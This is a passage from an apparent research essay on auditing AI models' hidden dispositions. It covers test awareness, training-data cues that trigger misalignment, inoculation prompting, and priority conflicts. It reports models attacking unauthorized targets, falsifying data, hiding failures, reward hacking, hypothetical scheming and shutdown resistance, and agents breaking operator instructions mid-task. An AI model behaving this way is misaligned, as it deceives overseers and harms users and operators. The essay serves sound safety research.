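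In another test, OpenAI gave models a nearly impossible hacking task and planted an easier, unauthorized target nearby. Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Critics argue that the setup is contrived and that Astra probably recognized it. OpenAI replies in part that Astra's reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the task was impossible on purpose. Both could be true. Either way, Astra's result on such an unusual task is weak evidence of how it would behave on ordinary ones.

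Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded this, the test exaggerates the danger. But in some real incidents, other developers' models went out of bounds after wrongly deciding that parts of their environment were simulated.

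If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, an audit could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If a model with this result never misbehaved when it recognized a test, and it recognized half the runs as tests, its rate in the other runs would be 0.34%, still below 1%. If it recognized 99% of them, the rate in the others would be 17%. The auditor can't determine which rate is right by counting how often the model mentions a test, because it may recognize one without saying so.

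Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle what caused its behavior either, as OpenAI acknowledges. An auditor can get better evidence by keeping the task the same, adding or removing signs of testing, and comparing the results. Starting from real sessions also helps, since GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested in simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Tests of the rare, dangerous situations that auditors most want to study are harder to disguise, because there are few real sessions to start from.

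### What a coverage claim should state

"The model passed 3,000 tests" tells a reader almost nothing. A useful claim about a coding agent might read like this:

The auditor randomly selected 3,000 unattended tasks, each two to six hours long, from the company's March records and had the new model redo them from the start. No final report concealed a failure that would have changed the customer's decision to use the code. For tasks of this kind, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such concealment is 0.1%. The tests did not cover longer tasks or access to payment systems. In 4% of runs, the model mentioned being tested.

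In the claim, the auditor first states how they generated the contexts, so that others can judge whether real use will resemble them, or repeat the audit with tasks from another month. If the auditor had used a search like SURF, they would have to state that and leave out the upper bound, because the prompts would not be a random sample of what users do.

The severity threshold can change the result more than any other choice. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior in 0.063% of tasks and for milder problems, such as overstating success, in 13.62%. Reporting either figure alone would mislead many readers.

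Auditors should count only independent samples, and count them separately for each context that might matter. If only 40 of the 3,000 tasks had ended in a failed test, the agent would have had only 40 chances to hide a failure, and the upper bound on the rate of concealment after a failure would be about 7%.

Known gaps in the tests are the easiest part to leave out, because the results don't show them. The auditor can find many by comparing the test environment with what the agent will be able to do after release, and listing every tool, permission and task length that the tests did not include.

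## Using training data to predict which contexts trigger a disposition

A list of untested tools and task lengths can miss input features that a model reacts to but nobody would think to list, such as a heading in the prompt or an unusually formal word. An auditor can look for these features in the model's training data. If the examples of a bad habit all shared a feature, that feature may have become a trigger, meaning that its presence in the input switches the disposition on. In the formula for weighted dispositions, the auditor is trying to guess what raises gᵢ(*x*) before seeing a failure.

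### How separate datasets create accidental links

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers usually combine many separate datasets for this, perhaps one for coding and another for refusing dangerous requests. Murray and colleagues call this "chunky" post-training. Each chunk is meant to teach a particular behavior, but its prompts also have unintended quirks of wording and format, and the model may learn to treat a quirk as the signal for that behavior.

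Tülu 3 provides clear examples because its developer, the research institute Ai2, published all of its training data. The model sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a prompt uses formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model also refuses many harmless questions about the iPhone 13, after training on several examples of refusals to give technical details of that phone.

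A keyword search is enough to explain the iPhone refusals. But nobody would search for "elucidate" without already suspecting it, so Murray and colleagues built TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), which works backward from a failure. To prepare, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. It then handles each failure in four steps:

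1. One language model describes the failed response in ten phrases without knowing what was wrong with it. A second, which does know, picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these phrases, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It looks up the prompts that led to those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt features occurs.
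4. It names the feature of the failed prompt whose cluster has the highest count as the likely trigger.

For the unwanted code, "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" came up in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The auditor should compare a count like this with how common the feature is across all training prompts, because a feature that most of them share would score high for any failure. Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models, and TURF traced this to prompts asking who created an AI model, which made up only 212 of the 1,000 matches. But just 220 of the roughly 940,000 training prompts concern the model's identity, so 1,000 prompts drawn at random would include about 0.23 of them on average, and 212 is about 900 times that.

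Even a very high count shows only a correlation. To test for a cause, Murray and colleagues changed the data and trained new models. They used a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model push back against users. About 250 of these prompts ask about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true inventions too. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he didn't invent it.

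Models trained on fewer of the 250 examples denied fewer true inventions, as did models trained with added examples in which the assistant accepts a true invention. All versions still rejected more than 90% of the false ones, so they still learned the intended lesson. Leaving out the larger dataset also lowered the background rate of wrong denials, which suggests that several datasets can contribute to one disposition.

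Later training doesn't reliably remove these links. In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others but generally didn't eliminate them, and they were present in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a model's training data can explain odd behavior in particular contexts, although the failures are mostly annoying rather than dangerous.

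### Misalignment that appears only with the right cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested common ways of preventing emergent misalignment and found a more serious version, in which models looked fine on the usual questions but misbehaved when a question resembled the bad training data.

One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a deliberately poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. The test used eight questions unrelated to cooking and a sea-related version of each, with 100 answers sampled for every version.

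With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three of the generic questions. On the sea-related versions of those questions, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one choosing historical figures for a seafood dinner party. The 1.4% rate amounts to one or two answers in 100 and could easily be chance. The 8.7% rate is hard to explain by chance, and the sea-related versions drew misaligned answers more often on most of the eight questions.

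With only 10% poisonous recipes, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to generic questions, so its misalignment was only partly conditional.

In the next experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, either mixed with ordinary helpful chat or followed by it. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming. The researchers also tested models trained on the same code paired with user requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a class. For these models, the cue was a note that the user was preparing class materials.

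| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users asked for | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in chat improved the models' behavior on ordinary prompts much more than their behavior with the cue. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate was below 0.4% on ordinary prompts, compared with 25.0% with the cue. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate with the cue by only about a tenth.

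An auditor who knows the cue needs far fewer prompts. At a failure rate of 22.3%, 12 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If the auditor instead draws prompts at random and one in 1,000 has this kind of formatting, the same chance requires about 13,400 prompts, assuming the model never fails otherwise.

Training on chat afterward worked far better than mixing it in. It left 0.41% of answers misaligned, roughly ten in 2,400, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. A rate that low is good for the developer but makes the auditor's job harder, because even with exactly the right cue, the auditor would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of catching at least one misaligned answer.

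The last row of the table qualifies the earlier finding that models don't become broadly misaligned when the users in their training data ask for the insecure code. GPT-4.1 did show broad misalignment when the question came with a note like those in its training data. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone doesn't explain the effect. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

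### Why an auditor can't clear a dataset on its own

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. On some individual questions, GPT-4o misbehaved most when trained on an intermediate share of insecure code, and less when the share was higher. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which bad examples had little effect alone but created a trigger when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

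The researchers attribute this to the contrast that clean examples provide. If every training example has both the same task and the same cue, the bad behavior could be linked to either one. Clean examples of the task without the cue indicate that the behavior goes with the cue. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. But an auditor who trains a test model on a suspicious dataset alone and sees nothing wrong can't conclude that the dataset is safe when combined with the rest of the training data.

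### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a more targeted way to limit the damage from bad examples. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then leave it out when they release the model. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, so training changes the model's default behavior less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that instructions that elicit the behavior more strongly before training work better as inoculations.

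The model may learn to misbehave whenever it sees the instruction or something like it. In a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models could still become misaligned when the system prompt was "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues got substantial misalignment from GPT-4.1 with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

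One experiment trained models on 3,000 harmless examples mixed with 90 in a distinctive format, in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography. When a prompt used that format, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" (inoculation) reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Putting the instruction back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

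Other triggers were much less predictable. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the Hitler persona 90% of the time in others. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the persona at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction and found that negating the instruction often still led to misbehavior. An auditor who tests an instruction should also test its opposite.

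Two changes to the training data helped. One was making it on-policy, which means training the model on its own answers instead of another model's. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. After on-policy training, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any visible effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

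The other change was to include the written reasoning that led to each wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt was 18.4% in the original setup and 3.1% with reasoning included. The reasoning may account for only part of this drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers generated answers in the same way but removed the reasoning before training. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the format may account for some of the improvement.

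### Evidence from a production-like setting

All of these experiments fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) came closer to how companies train models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, that study used reinforcement learning in a realistic setting, and the models learned to reward hack, meaning they earned reward by gaming a task's checks instead of doing the task. They also became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

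This pattern, which MacDiarmid and colleagues called context-dependent misalignment, closely resembles the coding agent that is honest in short chats and hides failures in long tasks. The cue is also much easier to guess than a Python string, because an auditor who knows all the safety training took place in chat has good reason to test every other setting.

Inoculation prompting worked better here than in the fine-tuning experiments, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The difference may come partly from on-policy training and written reasoning, both of which this setting used throughout. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that the model associates reward hacking less strongly with bad character than it does insecure code or a Nazi persona. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation prompt,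 so that reduction doesn't show how they would behave if a similar prompt appeared in deployment. When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried an off-policy version, misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks.

### Building matched pairs

An auditor can turn all this into a procedure. Suppose a company wants to audit its coding agent before release.

1. **List the suspect data.** The auditor looks for data in which bad behavior passed for good. One set of long debugging tasks, for example, might have used an automated grader that read only the agent's final summary.
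2. **Extract its form and topic.** The auditor looks for features that are common in this set and rare elsewhere. Here, the prompts might include a ticket number and ask for a summary under the heading "Status".
3. **Write matched pairs.** The auditor takes new tasks that end in a failed test and writes each prompt twice, with and without one cue, keeping everything else the same.
4. **Compare.** The auditor runs both versions many times on the agent, and on a control model that never trained on the suspect data.

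The control matters because a cue may change any model's behavior, for instance by making the task harder to read. Let *p* be the agent's rate of hiding failures and *p*₀ the control's. The effect that the suspect data might explain is

Effect = (*p* with cue − *p* without) − (*p*₀ with cue − *p*₀ without)

If the agent hides 31 failures in 200 runs with the "Status" heading and 4 in 200 without it, the difference is 13.5 percentage points. If the control hides 5 with the heading and 4 without it, its difference is 0.5 points. Subtracting this from the agent's difference leaves an effect of 13 points.

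Murray and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with Tülu 3. Some of its training tasks have a recognizable format and ask it to extract facts from a passage and answer "yes" or "no". The researchers put 1,500 logic questions in the same format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70% less on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which was trained on different data, barely changed. The format probably made Tülu 3 skip the step-by-step reasoning it needed.

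Some cues may work only in combination. If the heading matters only at the end of a long task, testing it in short chats will show no effect. Six suspected cues, each present or absent, give 64 combinations, so testing each combination 100 times takes 6,400 runs. That is manageable, whereas an auditor with no idea where to look faces trillions of combinations.

The rest of the prompt can also affect whether a disposition appears. Murray and colleagues found that putting any earlier conversation before an invention question made Tülu 3 less likely to deny a true fact, even when that conversation consisted of further denials. It makes sense to start with prompts that closely resemble the training examples, then move toward realistic conditions and see whether the effect persists.

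With access to the model's internals, an auditor can also rank possible cues before testing them. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured the activations of inoculated models just before they began to answer. Answers tended to be more misaligned when these activations were closer to the average for the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and misalignment was 0.89 for one size of Qwen2.5 and 0.77 for another, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity between prompts.

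The gap was much larger when the hidden behavior was writing in capital letters. Similarity in activations correlated with the behavior at 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in text had slightly negative correlations. These results come from one family of models and don't show that the activations cause the misbehavior, but an auditor only needs to know which prompts to test first.

### When the data doesn't give the cue away

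Most companies don't publish their post-training data, so an outside auditor usually can't carry out the first step. The developer could run the comparison and share the results, or give the auditor access under a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise, the auditor has to use a search like SURF, with cues guessed from public datasets.

Even with full access, someone has to recognize which data is suspect. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, using small datasets that looked ordinary but changed a model's behavior in unrelated ways. They asked machine learning researchers to read the data and pick a behavior it would cause from a list of eight. The researchers chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A version of GPT-5.6 chose correctly 86% of the time.

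The model's score somewhat overstates its ability. Most datasets caused more than one of the behaviors, and the model often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of them caused. When the only correct answer was the behavior that Ye and colleagues had designed the dataset to produce, the model scored 57% and the people 21%, while guessing would score 12.5%. Having a strong model read the data and propose side effects to test still makes sense. But the datasets were artificial, and predicting a behavior is easier than predicting both the behavior and the context that triggers it.

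Companies have missed such effects. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the model is markedly more honest in agent work, and in particular much less likely to leave flawed code unreported. Ye and colleagues write that the discovery informed the newer model's training, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that.

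Another approach is to simulate the training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a dataset and steered the untrained model with the result. This correctly predicted that one dataset would make Qwen3-14B fonder of pandas (25.8% predicted, 30.0% after real training). For another dataset, it predicted the model would name New York as its favorite place 83.0% of the time, but the figure after real training was 3.4%. They didn't test mixtures of normal and biased data, where an average would probably hide a disposition that depends on a rare cue.

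The size of these effects in current models is also uncertain. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026. In most of the experiments, they were fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, whereas companies use far more data and extensive reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so reading the prompts beforehand won't show what it learned to do. The auditor would need to look for cues in records of the attempts that earned reward.

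## Auditing the dispositions likely to prevail in novel, high-stakes situations

Several dispositions can be active at once and favor different actions, so knowing what triggers each one isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. For the coding agent in the earlier hospital example, the failed check may activate a disposition toward caution, and the deadline may activate one toward finishing the task. The stronger disposition at that moment determines what happens to the records. An auditor with this target tries to predict which disposition will prevail, concentrating on situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

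### How a long task can reverse the order

In the formula for weighted dispositions, suppose caution adds 2.0 to the score for pausing to ask for help and task completion adds 1.2 to the score for pressing on, so the agent pauses. If a long autonomous task multiplies the weight on completion by 2.5, that weight becomes 3.0 and the agent presses on. Any multiplier above about 1.67 (2.0 divided by 1.2) would have the same effect. The agent's caution is as strong as before, so a probe that measured only caution would not detect the change.

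Now suppose the 2.5 has two causes. Task length multiplies the weight on completion by 1.6, and the absence of a supervisor multiplies it by about 1.56. Suppose also that the agent chooses partly at random, pausing with probability σ(*d*), where σ is the logistic function and *d* is the weight on caution minus the weight on completion.

| Task | Caution | Completion | *d* | Chance of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
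| Short, supervised | 2.0 | 1.20 | +0.80 | 69% |
| Long, supervised | 2.0 | 1.92 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Short, unsupervised | 2.0 | 1.88 | +0.12 | 53% |
| Long, unsupervised | 2.0 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 27% |

An auditor who tested the first three kinds of task and recorded only the more common choice would write "pauses" each time, and would expect the same of the long, unsupervised task. An auditor who recorded the percentages could convert them back to values of *d* and find that length lowers *d* by 0.72 and lack of supervision lowers it by 0.68. Subtracting both from 0.80 gives −0.60, or a 35% chance of pausing. This forecast is too high because the two effects multiply in this example instead of adding, but it correctly predicts that pausing becomes the less common choice. With 400 runs of each kind of task, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points.

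### What training selects for

Theories of how training forms motivations can give the auditor a starting list of dispositions to test. The behavioral selection model, proposed in 2025, treats a trained system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads the training process to strengthen it. To judge whether training favors a motivation, the auditor works out how a system with that motivation would act, then checks whether the consequences would help the motivation keep its influence after release.

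Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from an automated rater. An agent that cares only about writing correct code will lose some reward, because a few of the tests are bound to be faulty. Several other motivations would earn the maximum:

| Motivation | What the system pursues | If developers credibly offer reward for a harmful act | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
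| Reward-seeking | Reward itself | Accepts | Probably acts as if training might still be going on |
| Influence-seeking | Keeping its influence over the system's behavior | Declines, since accepting would prompt retraining | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that influence would serve | Probably declines, for the same reason | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Mixed drives | Passing tests, pleasing the rater and so on | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives, but may resemble training |

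In the theory, reward-seeking and influence-seeking both count as "fitness-seeking". All four motivations produce the same behavior in training, so an auditor can't tell them apart from the training record, though they could lead to very different outcomes in the hospital. Offering a reward for a harmful act can expose a reward-seeker, but a schemer would probably pass that test.

Mixed drives are the case closest to fragmentation. The earlier objection that varied training favors more general motivations applies to them too. But developers may calculate reward in only a handful of ways, and one drive for each would then be enough. Specialized heuristics are also faster than reasoning from a distant goal. Another argument holds that scheming is more likely because a great many long-term goals would lead to it. Critics answer that the number of possible goals is weak evidence without knowing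 which ones neural networks tend to learn.

Current models probably don't have any of these motivations in pure form. Many finish training without learning tricks that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. The theory is therefore more useful for suggesting candidate motivations than for estimating how likely each one is. It also implies that if developers retrain a model every time it fails an audit, they select both for good motivations and for schemers capable of passing.

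### Whether reflection would merge the heuristics

The behavioral selection model includes little about how an agent's motivations might change when it thinks about them. In *Value Formation*, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that a capable agent would not remain a bundle of heuristics. At first, when heuristics conflict, the one with the highest activation strength wins. These strengths can have different ranges, so a heuristic whose strength ranges from 30 to 500 always beats one whose strength ranges from 0 to 10.

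Training then gives the agent a general ability to plan. The planner has no direct access to how the heuristics work, so it observes when they activate and infers what each one is for. It looks for a broader aim that would explain several of them, and pursues that aim instead. Ruthenis calls this "value compilation". This helps the agent because switching between heuristics makes it work against itself, wastes time on conflicts and leaves it with nothing to guide it when familiar cues are missing.

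Ruthenis gives the example of a person who is averse to killing, decides that the real point is to prevent deaths, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer. An AI agent might likewise follow a rule in every test and drop it the first time it had reason to rethink it. The values someone settles on also depend on the order of their experiences. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them may conclude "I like spiders" before meeting one and discovering a fear of them. If all three reactions had come up equally often from the start, the person might have reached a more lukewarm conclusion. Some heuristics, such as a refusal to reconsider certain principles, could survive by blocking reflection.

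Shard theorists dispute that the planner would take over. In their view, shards use planning as a tool, and a shard that values people would oppose any plan in which people die. They also deny that an intelligent agent must maximize one quantity everywhere. A utility function can describe how an agent trades ice cream for diamonds when both are available, even if the agent does not try to maximize that function in every situation. Defenders of the merger argument reply that people often overrule their own alarms. A hiker who hears rustling in the grass may tense up, then ignore the feeling because they know there are no predators in that forest.

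*Value systematization* takes an intermediate position. People work hard to make their moral views systematic but rarely do the same for their taste in food, and AI systems may systematize their values much less than humans do. That seems a sensible default assumption for current models, which have had little opportunity to reflect on their values. An auditor can also test whether an agent systematizes its values by giving it a set of value conflicts, having it write out and reconcile its priorities, and then repeating the conflicts. If its choices change, the priorities measured before reflection are a poor guide to how it will act on a task that gives it days to reflect.

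### Recovering an implicit constitution

A 2026 proposal for a science of model intentions provides terms for what an auditor should try to identify. It distinguishes a model's intentions, which are its objectives in one episode, from the motivational structure that produces them. That structure includes drives (stable tendencies toward certain actions or outcomes), values (standards for what counts as good or bad) and priorities (which drives or values override others).

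Developers often write a constitution or specification that sets out the priorities they want a model to follow. "Inverse constitution learning" would use the model's behavior, explanations and internals to reconstruct the priorities it actually follows. The aim is to rank these priorities and identify when the ranking changes. For example, the hospital agent might put privacy ahead of speed unless a delay would endanger a patient.

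Plain English may be too crude to describe a model's dispositions. Sycophancy, for example, might combine approval-seeking, instruction-following and uncertainty in a way that no short description captures. Some researchers also warn that maps of a model's whole motivational structure quickly become messy, and prefer to start from one incident and ask which motive explains it. For this kind of audit, it makes sense for auditors to recover only the priorities that could determine what the model does in a dangerous situation.

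The developer's own document can't replace this work, because its principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write requests that each set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models and scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of over 300,000 scenarios.

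Five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same published specification. In the scenarios where those five disagreed most, at least two of three AI judges found a problem with all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. Some of these scenarios exposed direct contradictions in the specification. For instance, refusing a request might violate the principle of assuming good intentions, while granting it would violate a safety rule. The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, so these percentages are uncertain.

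The models also had consistent leanings. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favored efficiency. These leanings are a plausible first draft of an implicit constitution, but they come from single answers to written requests. Safety filters also blocked many of the most dangerous requests while the researchers generated scenarios, so the conflicts that matter most here are underrepresented.

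### Measuring the weights in a conflict

An ordering shows which value wins but not by how much. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated the weights themselves using a psychological model of polite speech. A model has to say what someone would tell a friend about, for example, a cake that deserves one star out of five, choosing from eight replies such as "not amazing". The formula closely resembles the one for weighted dispositions:

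U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

The three terms represent being informative, making the listener feel good, and giving the listener a certain impression of how the speaker balances the two. The researchers estimated the weights (the ωs) that best explained each model's choices. Instructions to make someone feel good lowered the weight on information and raised the weight on impression in the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Instructions about goals generally changed the models' weights more than those of human volunteers. This is direct evidence that one sentence of context can reorder a model's priorities.

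Without special instructions, models that reasoned before answering generally tried harder to come across as informative, but when they were told to make someone feel good, a little reasoning strengthened the flattering pattern. This is weak evidence against *Value Formation*, because reasoning reinforced the priority set by the context and didn't return the models to one stable ordering. However, reasoning briefly about a cake is very different from an agent examining its own heuristics.

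Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied conflicts with higher stakes. In each one, the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave every goal an importance score G and every harm a severity score H. They then tested whether these scores could predict the model's choice when a goal and a harm conflicted:

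log-odds of choosing harm ≈ *a* + *b*·G − *c*·H

This formula explained more than half of the variation in conflicts that were not used to fit it. That is encouraging, because the auditor can measure importance and severity separately and then predict untested combinations. But much of the variation remains unexplained, and the result comes from one model.

Jaipersaud and Creager also presented the same conflicts in eight formats, ranging from a one-letter answer to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search for the relevant facts. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse but largely preserved the order of the conflicts from least to most risky. Having the model act through a software tool instead of answering in free text made harm more common. Making it discover the conflict for itself made harm less common, mostly because the model often never got as far as either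 option. They separate these effects with a simple identity:

rate of harm = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

Suppose that in 100 runs an agent acts harmfully in four, refuses in four, and never reaches the point of deciding in the other 92. It did harm in 4% of all runs, but in half of the runs where it made a decision. A more capable agent with the same priorities might find the conflict every time and do harm in 50 runs out of 100. Auditors should report both how often the agent reaches a decision and how often that decision is harmful, especially if they expect the next model to be better at finding such conflicts.

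### When priorities change during a task

The order of priority among values can also change partway through a job. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents received 12 requests in a row under a standing instruction that favored one value over another. One instruction told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. Comments in the code argued for repeating the check, and new ones appeared as the work went on.

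GPT-5 mini followed this instruction at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth request. It also never broke an instruction to export raw user records unless comments in favor of privacy appeared, in which case it broke the instruction almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke instructions without such comments but sometimes did with them. Grok Code Fast 1 tended to act against privacy instead, exporting user data without anonymizing it when the comments said this would improve accuracy.

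An auditor who examined only the first request would have concluded that GPT-5 mini puts its instructions ahead of security. By the end, the agent put security first, so anyone able to edit the code could invent security concerns to turn it against its operator. The agent met more comments as the task went on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task's length from that of the amount of persuasion. The codebases were also small, and the choices somewhat artificial.

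In very long tasks, an agent may break down rather than drift steadily. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model running out of room for its earlier work. An auditor would learn little about such runs from an average ordering of the agent's priorities, because the agent may no longer be following any of them reliably.

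### Evidence from inside the network

The maze-solving network described earlier is still the clearest case of competing dispositions, here to go to the cheese or to the corner, that researchers could partly control by changing internal activations. To check that the 11 cheese-tracking grids of activations influenced the network's route, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from the same grids in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

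Editing all 11 grids gave the researchers only partial control of the network. Moving the cheese steered it better, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The network was also harder to steer to squares farther from its route to the corner, which suggests that the pull toward the corner was still competing with the edits. The researchers never located the circuits behind that pull. An auditor in the same position could strengthen one disposition by editing the network's internals but would have to estimate the competing one from behavior, even in a network this small.

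*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested how well training history predicts an agent's choices in novel situations. The researchers trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, most of them first with one target and then with another. Each agent then chose between objects it had never seen together, including some with new colors and shapes. The researchers gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more common choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

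Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even if the second had nothing to do with them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would develop a strong preference for crosses and only a weak one for black. Reversing the order of the stages could produce quite different preferences. Brown and Young used rules like these to build a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. If it worked for language models, an auditor could use it to guess which early habits later training had hidden rather than removed.

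The 90% figure is compatible with the maze network's context-dependent goals because the experiments measured different things. Brown and Young tested each pair of objects in 100 mazes and counted how often the agent reached each object. This averages out distance, which influenced whether the maze network went for the cheese. An agent can have a clear average ranking and still reverse it whenever the less preferred object is close by.

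For language models, Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for an internal ordering that would predict conflicts between values. They gave each of ten values a number λ, called a loading. In the simplest version, they also read a single quantity *z*(*x*) from the model's activations in context *x*. The predicted margin between values *i* and *j* is

*m*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · *z*(*x*)

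An auditor who has studied honesty against helpfulness and privacy against helpfulness can therefore predict honesty against privacy without any examples of that conflict. Across five open models, the average AUROC for pairs left out of the fit was 0.69 to 0.81. Steering along the predicted directions also changed Qwen2.5-7B's behavior. On a scale from −100 to 100, its answers moved an average of 42.8 points between the two extremes of steering, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

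The predictions were weaker for conflicts between two protective values, and some were backward. Small estimation errors may explain this. Suppose the true loadings are −0.9 for helpfulness, 0.4 for honesty and 0.5 for privacy, but the auditor estimates 0.35 for privacy. Privacy's estimated lead over helpfulness shrinks from 1.4 to 1.25, so the auditor still correctly predicts that privacy wins. But its 0.1 lead over honesty becomes a 0.05 deficit, so the auditor wrongly predicts that honesty wins. This matters for high-stakes audits because the hardest decisions often set one protection against another. An emergency ward might ask the hospital agent for records that it isn't authorized to release, which would put patient privacy in conflict with patient safety.

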